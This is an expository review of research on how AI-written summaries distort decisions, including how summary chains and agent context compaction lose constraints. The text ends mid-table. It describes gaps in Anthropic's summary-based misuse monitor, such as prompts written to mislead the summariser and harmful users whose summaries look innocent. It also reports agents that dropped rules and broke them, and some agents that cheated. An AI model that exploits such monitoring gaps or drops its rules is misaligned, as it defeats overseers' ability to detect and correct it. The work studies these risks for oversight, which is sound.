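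Changes in tone can also affect decisions. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that 26% of summaries of product reviews and news interviews differed in tone from the original. In their purchase experiment (also described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*), 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. The researchers had picked summaries that made a neutral or negative review positive. People chose to buy about 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that people were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

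Such summaries are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks the changes down by direction for four models. About 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative Amazon review into a positive one. If all of these had the full effect on purchases, purchases across all summaries would rise by little more than one percentage point. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might reduce purchases.

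The 26% figure is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini labelled the tone of each text as positive, negative or neutral, and its labels matched buyers' star ratings for 92% of reviews in a test. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, those mistakes alone would make the two labels differ about 15% of the time. Even a real change in tone may not affect the decision. In one of the researchers' examples, a mixed review of a tablet became a negative summary, but the buyer is returning the tablet in both texts.

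In the theory, a consistent change in tone need not lose any information. If a model always made reviews sound slightly warmer than they were, a calibrated reader could correct for it. But Alessa and colleagues found changes in both directions, and a reader can't tell from the summary alone which reviews changed.

Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, instead judged 30 days of market commentaries, both morning briefs and closing reports, by the trades that followed. Three experienced investors and three language models read either a commentary from a financial news channel or one that GPT-4o had written from the day's news, then picked shares they felt confident would rise or fall. The table shows how often they were right, averaged over the three people or the three models. The ranges cover two ways of choosing which companies GPT-4o wrote about.

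| Investors and commentary | Journalists' text | GPT-4o's text |
|---|---|---|
| People, morning | 37% | 46% |
| People, closing | 47% | 55–58% |
| Models, morning | 42% | 45% |
| Models, closing | 62% | 56–58% |

People did better with GPT-4o's text on average, but the models did better with the journalists' closing reports, which is another reason not to treat model readers as stand-ins for people. GPT-4o's commentaries may also have favoured good news. After reading its morning briefs, the human investors made an average of 0.56 or 0.96 sell decisions, depending on how the companies were chosen, compared with 1.36 after the journalists' briefs. Sell decisions did not clearly drop with its closing reports.

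Only three people took part, and each picked different shares, so chance could explain much of this. GPT-4o also did not summarise the journalists' texts, so the experiment compares two reports rather than a report with the record it summarises. It still illustrates a weakness of common automatic scores, which are higher when a text shares more words with an expert's version. GPT-4o's commentaries differed considerably from the journalists', but people traded no worse when using them.

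### Claims broader than the evidence

Scientific findings are limited by who took part, how long the study lasted and what it measured. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined whether 4,900 summaries by ten models preserved those limits. They looked for three changes: a result about the people studied became a claim about a whole category, the past tense became the present, or a description became a recommendation.

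Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles themselves.

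One original text described a 26-week trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes who were taking either no other treatment or certain standard ones. Two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo, but the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The same sentence could have summarised a ten-year trial, or one in which patients also lost weight. The summary may be enough for a doctor who wants to control a similar patient's blood sugar for six months. But a doctor choosing a treatment for many years, or hoping to reduce the patient's weight, can't tell from it whether the trial supports the choice.

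Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes in wording, including changes of tense that might never affect a doctor's decision, so their percentages don't measure how often a summary would change a decision. They found that summaries often leave out limits, and whether this matters depends on the decision.

### Whether newer models do better

In these tests, newer models did not reliably improve on older ones. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened scientific conclusions more often than their predecessors. Alessa and colleagues later added two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, and found that they changed the tone of 27.8% and 26.5% of reviews. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models did so in 14.5% to 16% of reviews, although Phi-3, an older small model, did so in 34.5%. All of these models are now well behind the best available. Liu and colleagues tested much stronger models, but people still ranked the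 human summary above each model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons.

More recent evidence comes from research agents, which read many documents and write a report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven of these agents on four sets of research questions in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026). They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. They first extract a report's main conclusions. One model then searches all the documents the report cites for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. A judge model compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table counts scores of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe, and gives ranges across the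 four sets of questions.

| System | Material overstatement | Severe overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The best systems overstated about a quarter of their conclusions, and rates varied widely between systems. Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports but overstated the most, so the extra length did not preserve the limits on its conclusions. A model scored the reports, and the exact percentages depend on what it counted as material.

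An ordinary citation check can miss an overstated conclusion. One conclusion from these reports was that generating images piece by piece, as language models generate text, looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. A cited paper on a piece-by-piece system reported that people preferred the system's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but the system scored lower on an automated test in a table in the same paper. Someone checking the citation would find support for the conclusion and might stop there, without looking for the evidence against it.

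The ranking of developers also changed between studies. The Claude models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in 2025 preserved scientific limits best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. In the 2026 tests, the two Claude systems overstated about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT systems. These results don't contradict each other, because summarising one abstract is a different task from writing a report on many documents. But an overseer can't assume that a model family that did well on one task will do as well on another, or that its next version will.

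### What reduces the loss

Asking for accuracy can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee found that instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although the instruction seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

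Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and every kind of distortion. For example, making negative words less likely reduced changes of tone in one Llama model's review summaries from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share that concentrated on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

The financial study had more success with a contextual prompt, which told the model to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting facts needed to interpret each important point. The researchers also tried merging summaries from two models, and a method they call agentic context compression, in which two models each write a contextual summary and an agent searches the source wherever the summaries disagree. The agent then chooses the summary that overstates less, or the one with better coverage if they are about equal on that. It can't edit the text, because in early trials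 editing tended to separate facts from their context. The table shows the resulting decision flips, averaged over the two decision models.

| Text read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Contextual summary | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audited choice between two contextual summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |
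| Original with low-information words deleted | 49.8% | 59.7% |

For filings, the contextual prompt removed about a third of the flips without making the summaries noticeably longer. For earnings calls, the improvement was small and could be due to chance. Unlike the plain prompt, the contextual prompt also named the investment judgement the reader would make, so some of the gain may have come from that and not from the request for context. The theory gives a reason to expect this, since a writer who knows the decision can tell which records are safe to pool.

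The audit added less, and its advantage over the contextual prompt alone was not statistically significant. With Gemini as the reader, using the audit to choose between two summaries led to flips on 20.3% of filings and 18.5% of earnings calls, compared with 22.3% and 22.2% when choosing between the same two at random. Only the difference for earnings calls was significant. The worst method in the table deletes the words that carry the least information in the statistical sense, so this measure can be a poor guide to what a reader needs to make a decision.

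The researchers also tried the audited summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. With them, the correlation between forecast and actual returns was 23.8% higher than with plain summaries and 8.3% higher than with the original documents. Unless the summaries added information, an ideal reader would have done at least as well with the originals, so the forecasting model may have had trouble using the full text. In the main experiment, the goal was to preserve the decision a model made from the full text. Even the audited summaries changed about one decision in five, roughly three times as often as rereading the original did.

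## Summaries of summaries and risks that add up

The measurements so far concern one summary of one document, but overseers often read summaries of summaries. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent that works for hours has to replace its history with a summary several times, and each new summary covers the previous one. The agent's closing message may then go into a digest of many agents' work. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* warns that losses may recur at each step and grow, but it measured only one step.

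### Why a chain can only lose

Suppose one writer turns the record into a report using table $G_1$, and a second writer turns that report into a shorter one using $G_2$. If the record's table is $P$, the two reports have tables $PG_1$ and $PG_1G_2$. The rows of $G_1G_2$ also add up to one, so a garbling of a garbling is again a garbling of the record. The second report is also a garbling of the first, so an ideal reader never does better with it. For a chain of reports $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$, the compression loss splits into one part for each stage:

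$$V(P)-V(Q_n)=\big[V(P)-V(Q_1)\big]+\big[V(Q_1)-V(Q_2)\big]+\dots+\big[V(Q_{n-1})-V(Q_n)\big].$$

No stage's part of the loss is negative, just as no stage can add bits about the state under the data-processing inequality. The total is therefore zero only if every stage loses nothing, and no later writer can make up for an earlier loss. In Decision 2, for example, Report A has a compression loss of 0.2, so every summary of it loses at least that much. In Decision 1, a chain that starts from Report A can be any length and lose nothing, provided each writer keeps "problem" and "no problem" apart. These results hold on average, but in a single case a second mistake may cancel the first. The number of decision flips can therefore fall from one stage to the next even while the expected loss rises.

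Small losses accumulate. Imagine that a series of writers pass along Report B, and that each of them overlooks one danger in ten but never raises a false alarm. After $n$ stages a danger is still in the report with probability $0.9^n$, and the expected loss in Decision 2 is

$$10\times 0.1\times(1-0.9^n)=1-0.9^n.$$

This is 0.1 after one stage, 0.41 after five and 0.65 after ten. After 22 stages it would exceed 0.9, the expected loss from stopping everything, so an ideal reader would ignore the report. To be calibrated, a reader also has to know how long the chain is. After ten stages, 6.7% of "no danger" reports are wrong, but someone who knows only the last writer's error rate would estimate 1.1%.

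Deficiency limits how fast losses can build up. Suppose someone can fake the record from the first report with an error of at most $\delta_1$ in every state, and the first report from the second with an error of at most $\delta_2$. They can then fake the first report from the second, and use it to fake the record, with a total error of at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$. The errors at most add because processing two distributions in the same way can't move them further apart. For losses in a range of width $K$, the whole chain therefore loses at most $K(\delta_1+\delta_2)$, and longer chains add one such term for each extra summary.

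All of this assumes that each writer sees only the previous report. A writer who goes back to the record can restore what an earlier summary left out, but this is expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. Having Claude Fable 5 write a 100,000-token summary from the full history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do this again for every question. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code therefore keep the full history in storage but work from the latest summary. Tirmazi and colleagues prove limits for a single summary, which is the agent's best case, and leave repeated summarising as an open problem.

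### A hundred passes

Digests also combine reports on many separate items. Even if each report keeps everything needed to decide about its own item, the reports together can lose a great deal of information about the whole. For example, an overseer might have to accept or reject each of 100 components in a system. If accepting a component with a serious fault has a loss of 19 and rejecting a sound one has a loss of 1, the overseer should accept any component whose chance of a serious fault is below 5%. A report of "pass" or "fail" by this standard contains all the information needed for that decision.

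Now the overseer has to decide whether to launch the whole system. If each component has a chance $p$ of a serious fault, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fault is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}.$$

This is about 87% when $p$ is 2% and about 1% when $p$ is 0.01%, but both systems come with the same list of 100 passes.

Suppose the two kinds of system are equally common, launching a system with any serious fault causes a loss of 10, and delaying a sound one causes a loss of 1. An overseer who knows each component's chance of a serious fault delays the first kind and launches the second, for an expected loss of 0.12. An overseer who has only the list of passes estimates a 44% chance of a serious fault and delays every system, for an expected loss of 0.56. The list doesn't improve the decision here because every component passes in both kinds of system.

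A stricter pass mark would help, but it would have to be about fifty times stricter. The overseer should launch only if the chance of any fault is below 9%, and 100 equally risky components meet that limit only if each has a chance below 0.095%. A component with a 1% chance of a fault would fail that mark even if the other 99 were almost perfect and the system was safe enough to launch. Reporting the chances themselves is better. If the faults are independent, the chance that the whole system is sound is the product of the chances that each component is sound, and the digest can give the overseer that one number.

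Item reports are jointly sufficient if each one is sufficient for the state of its own component and each component's record depends on that component alone, because the likelihood of all the records is then the product of the separate likelihoods. A pass verdict does not meet the first condition, since it keeps only the information needed for one decision. The second condition fails when the same flawed test checked several components.

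### Faults and mistakes that items share

Even the exact chance of a serious fault in each component doesn't show whether the faults tend to occur together. In each row of this table, every component has a 2% chance of a serious fault.

| How the faults are related | At least one fault | Ten or more faults |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87% | 0.003% |
| One system in ten comes from a bad process, which gives each of its components a 20% chance of a fault | 10% | 10% |
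| All the components rely on one shared part, so all are faulty or none is | 2% | 2% |

Independent faults are the worst case if a single fault can bring the system down, but by far the best case if the system has spare components and can tolerate nine faults. Neither an overseer who reads "2%" in a hundred reports nor a model that summarizes them can determine which row applies.

Mistakes in the reports can be related in the same way. If one model wrote all 100 and doesn't recognise a certain kind of fault, it has probably missed that fault wherever it occurs. When faults are independent, an overseer who spot-checks one component and finds a fault that its report missed learns nothing about the other 99. But if the fault is in a part that all the components rely on, they are all faulty. The overseer therefore needs to know what the components and their reports have in common, such as a supplier,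 a test or a summariser. A writer who describes one component at a time has little reason to mention this.

### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses a chain of summaries to look for misuse of a feature, released in October 2024, that lets its model Claude operate a computer. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how it works:

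1. A model summarises each interaction, which consists of a prompt and Claude's response. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these interaction summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
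3. The summariser's instructions define tiers of harm, with examples, and it assigns one of them. It also has to flag openly harmful behaviour that the definitions don't cover. In this way it picked up attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.
4. Staff use the tiers to choose which usage summaries to review. If a reviewer agrees that a summary points to a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of others. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban.

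The second stage exists because some harms are visible only in aggregate. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Suppose one account in a thousand runs a click farm, and an interaction from such an account is three times as likely to include a click on an advert as one from an ordinary account. One interaction with such a click raises the chance that the account runs a click farm from 0.1% to 0.3%, which would hardly justify any action. Ten of them, if they are independent evidence, raise it to 98%. A filter that labels each interaction harmful or harmless would label all ten harmless, and no later stage could recover the pattern from those labels. The interaction summaries can preserve the pattern, but only if they mention the adverts.

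Anthropic's staff compared summaries of interactions with the originals, some of which came from real users and some from internal attempts to provoke misuse. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. A summary met either standard if it received one of the top two ratings on a four-point scale, so minor flaws were acceptable.

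These ratings don't show how good the usage summaries are. The raters considered one interaction at a time, so a summary could seem complete to them without an advertiser's name that becomes important only when it turns up in fifty other interactions. If 2% of summaries are too incomplete, a user with 300 interactions has about six of them. This makes little difference to detecting a click farm, which leaves traces in many interactions, but it could hide a user who makes a single dangerous request. Gaps may also be more common in summaries of misuse, because someone planning it could write prompts to mislead the summariser. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make this harder.

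Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of usage summaries is harder to measure, since these contain more abstract inferences. They found the summaries highly reliable in practice and checked the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements, but published no figures for this. Reviewers opened the underlying prompts only if the usage summary already suggested a violation, so the check could catch false alarms but not a harmful user whose summary looked innocent.

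The citations and the random sample let reviewers get around the limits of a chain of summaries because they lead back to the record. But they can still miss omissions. If a usage summary covers 300 interactions and leaves out three harmful ones, a random sample of 20 of the 300 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of those three.

### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Models can lose information quickly when they rewrite a text repeatedly, even if nobody asks them to shorten it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, while another model checked how many of the original facts survived. Facts survived much better through French than through Thai. In the hardest version, two models shared the work, and each round went from English through French, Thai, Chinese and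 German and back to English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only 5% of the facts were still correct. In one chain through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined for dropping stone slabs on a car became a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it.

These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's best, but one result is still useful for thinking about chains. At a temperature close to zero, translation through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised. Once a text reaches a form the model reproduces exactly, further rounds lose nothing. At higher temperatures, the losses continued.

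For stronger models and longer documents, the best evidence comes from Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and sheet music, and pairs of editing tasks in which the second undoes the first, so a perfect editor would return the original. One pair splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. The table shows how much of the content survived.

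| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |

A short test can be a poor guide to a long chain of edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. The losses also didn't build up at a steady rate. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing the same fraction in each pair of edits, 56% of the content would have survived 20 edits instead of 71.5%. It kept losing content, though, and less than 60% survived 100 edits.

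The averages make the decline look smoother than it is. Most pairs of edits did almost no damage, but a few lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more, and these account for about 80% of the total loss. An overseer who checks one randomly chosen stage will therefore usually find nothing wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly replaced it with something incorrect, which a reader of the final version may find harder to notice.

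Python code was an exception, with 17 of the 19 models losing practically nothing. Newer models also did much better. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%, compared with 14.7% for GPT-4o, which was released 16 months earlier. The best current models are newer still and may lose less.

### Agents that summarise their own history

An agent that condenses its own context takes a greater risk than an editor, because it has to leave things out. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project rules in a simulated conversation, such as deploying only to European regions, and had a model summarise it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. The second round lost about a third of the rules that had survived the first, so testing only one round would have greatly understated the risk. Each round also compressed the text further,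 which probably explains part of the decline. The model then broke the lost rules without expressing any doubt. Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival way of storing facts, but larger tests by another group broadly support their finding.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Three rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet and building on the original program. The agents were instructed to keep such constraints in their summaries, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Across all its summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the rise between the first and thirtieth summaries may reflect which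 models wrote the later ones, as the two GPT models summarised very often.

The agents' scores on this task changed little with the number of summaries. An agent can look up its progress in the files it has written, but the rules appeared only in the original instructions, so an overseer couldn't tell from the scores that the rules had been lost. Salle and colleagues didn't find that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary. The loss still matters to an overseer who relies on the agent's final report, since an agent that no longer has a rule in its context can't say whether it followed that rule.

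Losses can also be sudden. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, followed an agent that kept notes on how to do its tasks and rewrote them after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had without notes.

Zhang and colleagues avoid such collapses by storing the notes as separate items. A language model proposes additions and changes, but ordinary software merges them, so no model rewrites the whole text. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to users' instructions. Ordinary summaries kept only 17% of these instructions on average. When a separate program extracted them and attached them to the summary, over 90% survived.

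## When a shorter report helps a human reader, and when it misleads

A shorter report can sometimes help people decide better than they would with the full record. By Blackwell's theorem, it can't do this for an ideal reader, who takes in everything without effort and weighs it correctly. People run out of attention before they reach the part that matters, and they give some evidence too much weight and some too little. *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning* (Deimen and Rivera Mora, 2026) shows that more information can also hurt people who partly choose what to believe, if there are limits on the beliefs they can choose. But a shorter report can mislead readers if they assume that whatever it leaves out doesn't matter.

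### Holding something back from an inattentive reader

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) studied when a well-meaning writer should withhold information from a reader for whom attention takes effort. The writer chooses what information to make available. The reader knows the writer's rule for choosing and can take in all of that information or any coarser or noisier version of it. Both want the reader to decide well, but only the reader also wants to save effort.

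In *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022), the writer is a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The correct answer $\theta$ to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0), and the student may answer with any number $a$ from −1 to 1. If the student starts with belief $\mu$ and ends up with belief $\nu$, the student's total loss is

$$(a-\theta)^2+\kappa\,\lVert\nu-\mu\rVert^2.$$

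The first term is the size of the mistake, and it is all the teacher cares about. The second is the effort of moving away from the starting belief, and $\kappa$ sets how costly that effort is. The student bothers to tell two messages apart only if they call for sufficiently different answers:

$$(a_1-a_2)^2\;\ge\;\kappa\,\lVert\nu_1-\nu_2\rVert^2.$$

If the teacher reveals everything, the squared distance between the beliefs behind any two messages is 2. "True" and "false" call for answers that are 2 apart, so the student benefits from separating them until $\kappa$ reaches 2. "True" and "uncertain" call for answers that are 1 apart, so the student stops separating them once $\kappa$ exceeds 1/2. Between those values, the student learns only whether each answer leans true or false, and randomly treats uncertain questions as leaning one way or the other.

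The teacher can improve on this by withholding something. The table gives the average losses if the three answers are equally likely.

| Cost of attention, $\kappa$ | What the teacher makes available | Mistakes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Everything | 0.222 | 0.133 |
| 0.6 | 7% of true and false questions appear as uncertain | 0.045 | 0.351 |
| 1 | Everything | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | All uncertain questions appear as true | 0.167 | 0.333 |

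When $\kappa$ is 0.6, the teacher mixes a few true and false questions in with the uncertain ones. The correct answer for "uncertain" is still 0, but the belief behind it is slightly closer to the others. This makes it just worthwhile for the student to distinguish it, and mistakes fall by four fifths. When $\kappa$ is 1, the teacher leaves only the distinction between false and everything else, which the student learns perfectly.

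The student has to work harder in both cases. The combined total of mistakes and effort rises from 0.36 to 0.40 when $\kappa$ is 0.6, and from 0.44 to 0.50 when it is 1, so the student would rather have seen everything. Withholding information makes sense only for someone who cares more about the decision than about the reader's time. An organisation that is accountable for what its overseers approve may well have those priorities.

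If a question has only two possible answers, the student cannot settle for a rougher distinction, so withholding information can only reduce what the student learns. Lipnowski and colleagues call this the case of a single issue, and they prove that full information is then best for every decision, however much effort attention takes. This does not always hold with three or more possible answers. The running example has three, so withholding could help there. An overseer who skims the full record might settle for a rough sense of how bad the work is, without establishing whether a fault is dangerous.

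To use this result, the writer has to know how much effort attention takes for the reader. A student with a $\kappa$ of 0.4 would take in everything and make no mistakes. But if the teacher prepared the lesson for a $\kappa$ of 0.6, the same student would make mistakes averaging 0.045 for no benefit.

### A verdict in clear cases and evidence in close ones

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether a boss should get "all the details" or just an "executive summary". They study a reader who puts effort into working out what the writer's message means, and they measure that effort by the mutual information between the message and what the reader takes from it. Their model suits an overseer reading a report, unlike the model with the teacher, which suits an overseer searching through data.

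They too find that full disclosure is always best with two states. With any number of states, it is also best if the reader's attention is fixed, because withholding information helps only by getting the reader to pay more attention. An overseer with exactly ten minutes will use all ten whatever the writer provides, and does best when free to choose from everything. This result assumes that the reader can pick out the most useful information, however long the text. The overseer in an earlier example could read only the last line of a log and could not choose what to read, which is why a one-line count of failed tests helped.

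Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, worked out what the best report contains when the reader must choose between two actions. The writer merges the cases where choosing correctly matters a great deal or a moderate amount, and gives full detail only where it matters little. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel describes this as giving a definitive recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and letting readers learn for themselves otherwise.

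The most detail goes where the least is at stake, with "stakes" meaning the difference in expected loss between the two actions. In Decision 2, the two actions have the same expected loss when the chance of danger is 1/11, or about 9%, so work with roughly that chance of danger is a close call, however serious the danger would be.

A simplified example shows why merging helps. Suppose an overseer reads a message carefully only if the wrong action would cause an average loss of at least 5. The overseer would only glance at a message used just for cases where the loss would be 2. If the writer uses the same message for those cases and an equal number where the loss would be 10, the average is 6, and the overseer reads carefully in all of them. If the message also covered an equal number of close calls, where the loss is near zero, the average would fall to about 4, and the overseer would only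 glance at it.

The earlier result that a recommendation is enough for a choice between two actions holds only for readers who pay full attention. An inattentive reader would sometimes ignore a bare recommendation, so it is not best to give only a recommendation every time.

The writer must also follow a fixed rule that the reader knows. A writer who decides case by case what to say will exaggerate to get attention, even if the writer and reader want the same decision. Bloedel and Segal show that in that case the reader can learn, at most, which action is better. For a language model, written instructions could serve as the fixed rule if the model follows them.

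### A two-way signal for loan specialists

These models describe readers who allocate their attention perfectly. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether real people decide better with less information. About 150 loan specialists, averaging 12 years in the field, decided whether to approve simplified versions of real loan applications. An AI model trained on 300,000 past applicants estimated the chance that each applicant would repay on time. The specialists earned 10 cents for each correct approval or refusal.

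Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions. In one, they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the AI's estimate. In the other three, they saw the application and whether the estimate was above or below a threshold.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's full estimate | 70% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
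| Application and whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

Specialists did 4 percentage points better with the signal at 50% than with the full estimate, and 6 points better than with no AI. Comparing decisions on the same applications reduces the gain over the full estimate to 2.9 points, still statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster than with the full estimate. They did no better with the signals at 30% and 70% than with no AI, so the benefit depended on the threshold. Since both kinds of mistake mattered equally, someone who saw only the AI's estimate should approve when it was above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that this threshold would be close to the best.

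A signal with only two values can help because the specialists gave their own reading of the application too much weight. Suppose the AI gives one applicant a 60% chance of repaying and another 90%, and an ideal reader would approve both. A specialist who dislikes both applications takes 20 points off each estimate, leaving 40% and 70%, and refuses the first applicant. If the specialist sees only "above 50%" for each applicant, and the two kinds of applicant are equally common, their belief about each is the average of 40% and 70%, or 55%, so they approve both. But a specialist who takes off 30 points would average 45% and refuse both, whereas with the full estimates they would have approved the stronger applicant.

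Braghieri (2026) shows in *Paternalistic Information Design* that, in general, merging signals for a biased reader achieves the best possible result only if the merged categories are both lossless and safe. A lossless category keeps the full value of the information because, as in the earlier condition, all its records share a best action. A safe category leads the reader to take that action despite the bias. "Above 50%" is lossless for these two applicants, but safe only for the milder sceptic. Braghieri also proves that this approach works least well for the decisions in which information is most valuable.

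The AI had seen everything in the application, so the specialists had no useful information to add. Anyone who always followed its estimates would have been right 82% of the time. The two-way signal helped because people overruled the AI less often, and overruling it could only make decisions worse on average. An overseer who knows something the AI doesn't, like the one in an earlier example who ran an eleventh test by hand, may need the full estimate to combine it with what they know.

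Readers may not choose the format that suits them. When the specialists could choose, 69 asked for the full estimate, 45 for a two-way signal and 35 for no AI. Of those who had done best with a two-way signal, half chose the full estimate. With only ten decisions per condition, though, which format a person did best with was partly luck.

### A fact-checking study that favours the full estimate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a different conclusion with people who checked whether statements were true. The AI's estimates were calibrated, so statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true 70% of the time. For each estimate $x$, the researchers measured $V(x)$, how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing $x$. If people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's signal conveys, $V$ is enough to predict how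 accurate they would be with any shortened signal.

If a signal merges equally common estimates of 60% and 90%, people respond as they would to 75%. Merging them therefore changes accuracy from the average of $V(0.6)$ and $V(0.9)$ to $V(0.75)$, where $V(p)$ is people's accuracy when they see an estimate of $p$. The measured $V$ was convex, so merging estimates never helps, and people should see the full estimate for every statement they judge.

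When the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI alone. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the confident cases and have people decide the rest using its full estimate, although the estimate added almost nothing for those remaining statements. If people had to make every decision, they did best with the full estimate, but a three-level "stoplight" signal did about as well. In a second experiment with five policies, each policy's measured accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

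The loan specialists had nothing to add to the AI's estimate, but the fact-checkers did. In the fact-checking study, the best mix of automation and human judgement clearly beat the AI alone (GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024). The two studies also rest on different assumptions. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that when people's own evidence overlaps with the AI's, as it did in the loan experiment, their accuracy won't depend only on the disclosed probability. A result from one setting may therefore not carry over to the other.

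Although the two studies disagree about full disclosure, neither gives much reason to think that a person needs a precise number, provided the cutoffs between levels are well chosen. The loan specialists did better with two levels than with the full estimate, and the fact-checkers did about as well with three levels as with it. People in both studies also relied too little on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that this came almost entirely from participants' overconfidence in their own judgement, since participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. If the same is true of overseers, assuring them that a report is reliable may not help much.

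The argument for human fact-checkers also weakens as AI improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still leave a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

### When better wording matters more than length

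Both experiments shortened a single number, but most reports are text. In July 2026, researchers tested text summaries by having a strong language model explain invented languages to a weaker one. They built 48 languages from grammatical rules found in real languages. For each one, the strong model saw 100 example translations and wrote a summary of the grammar. The weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then translated 40 new phrases. Both models had a glossary, so the summary only needed to explain the grammar.

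| What Gemma read | Correct translations |
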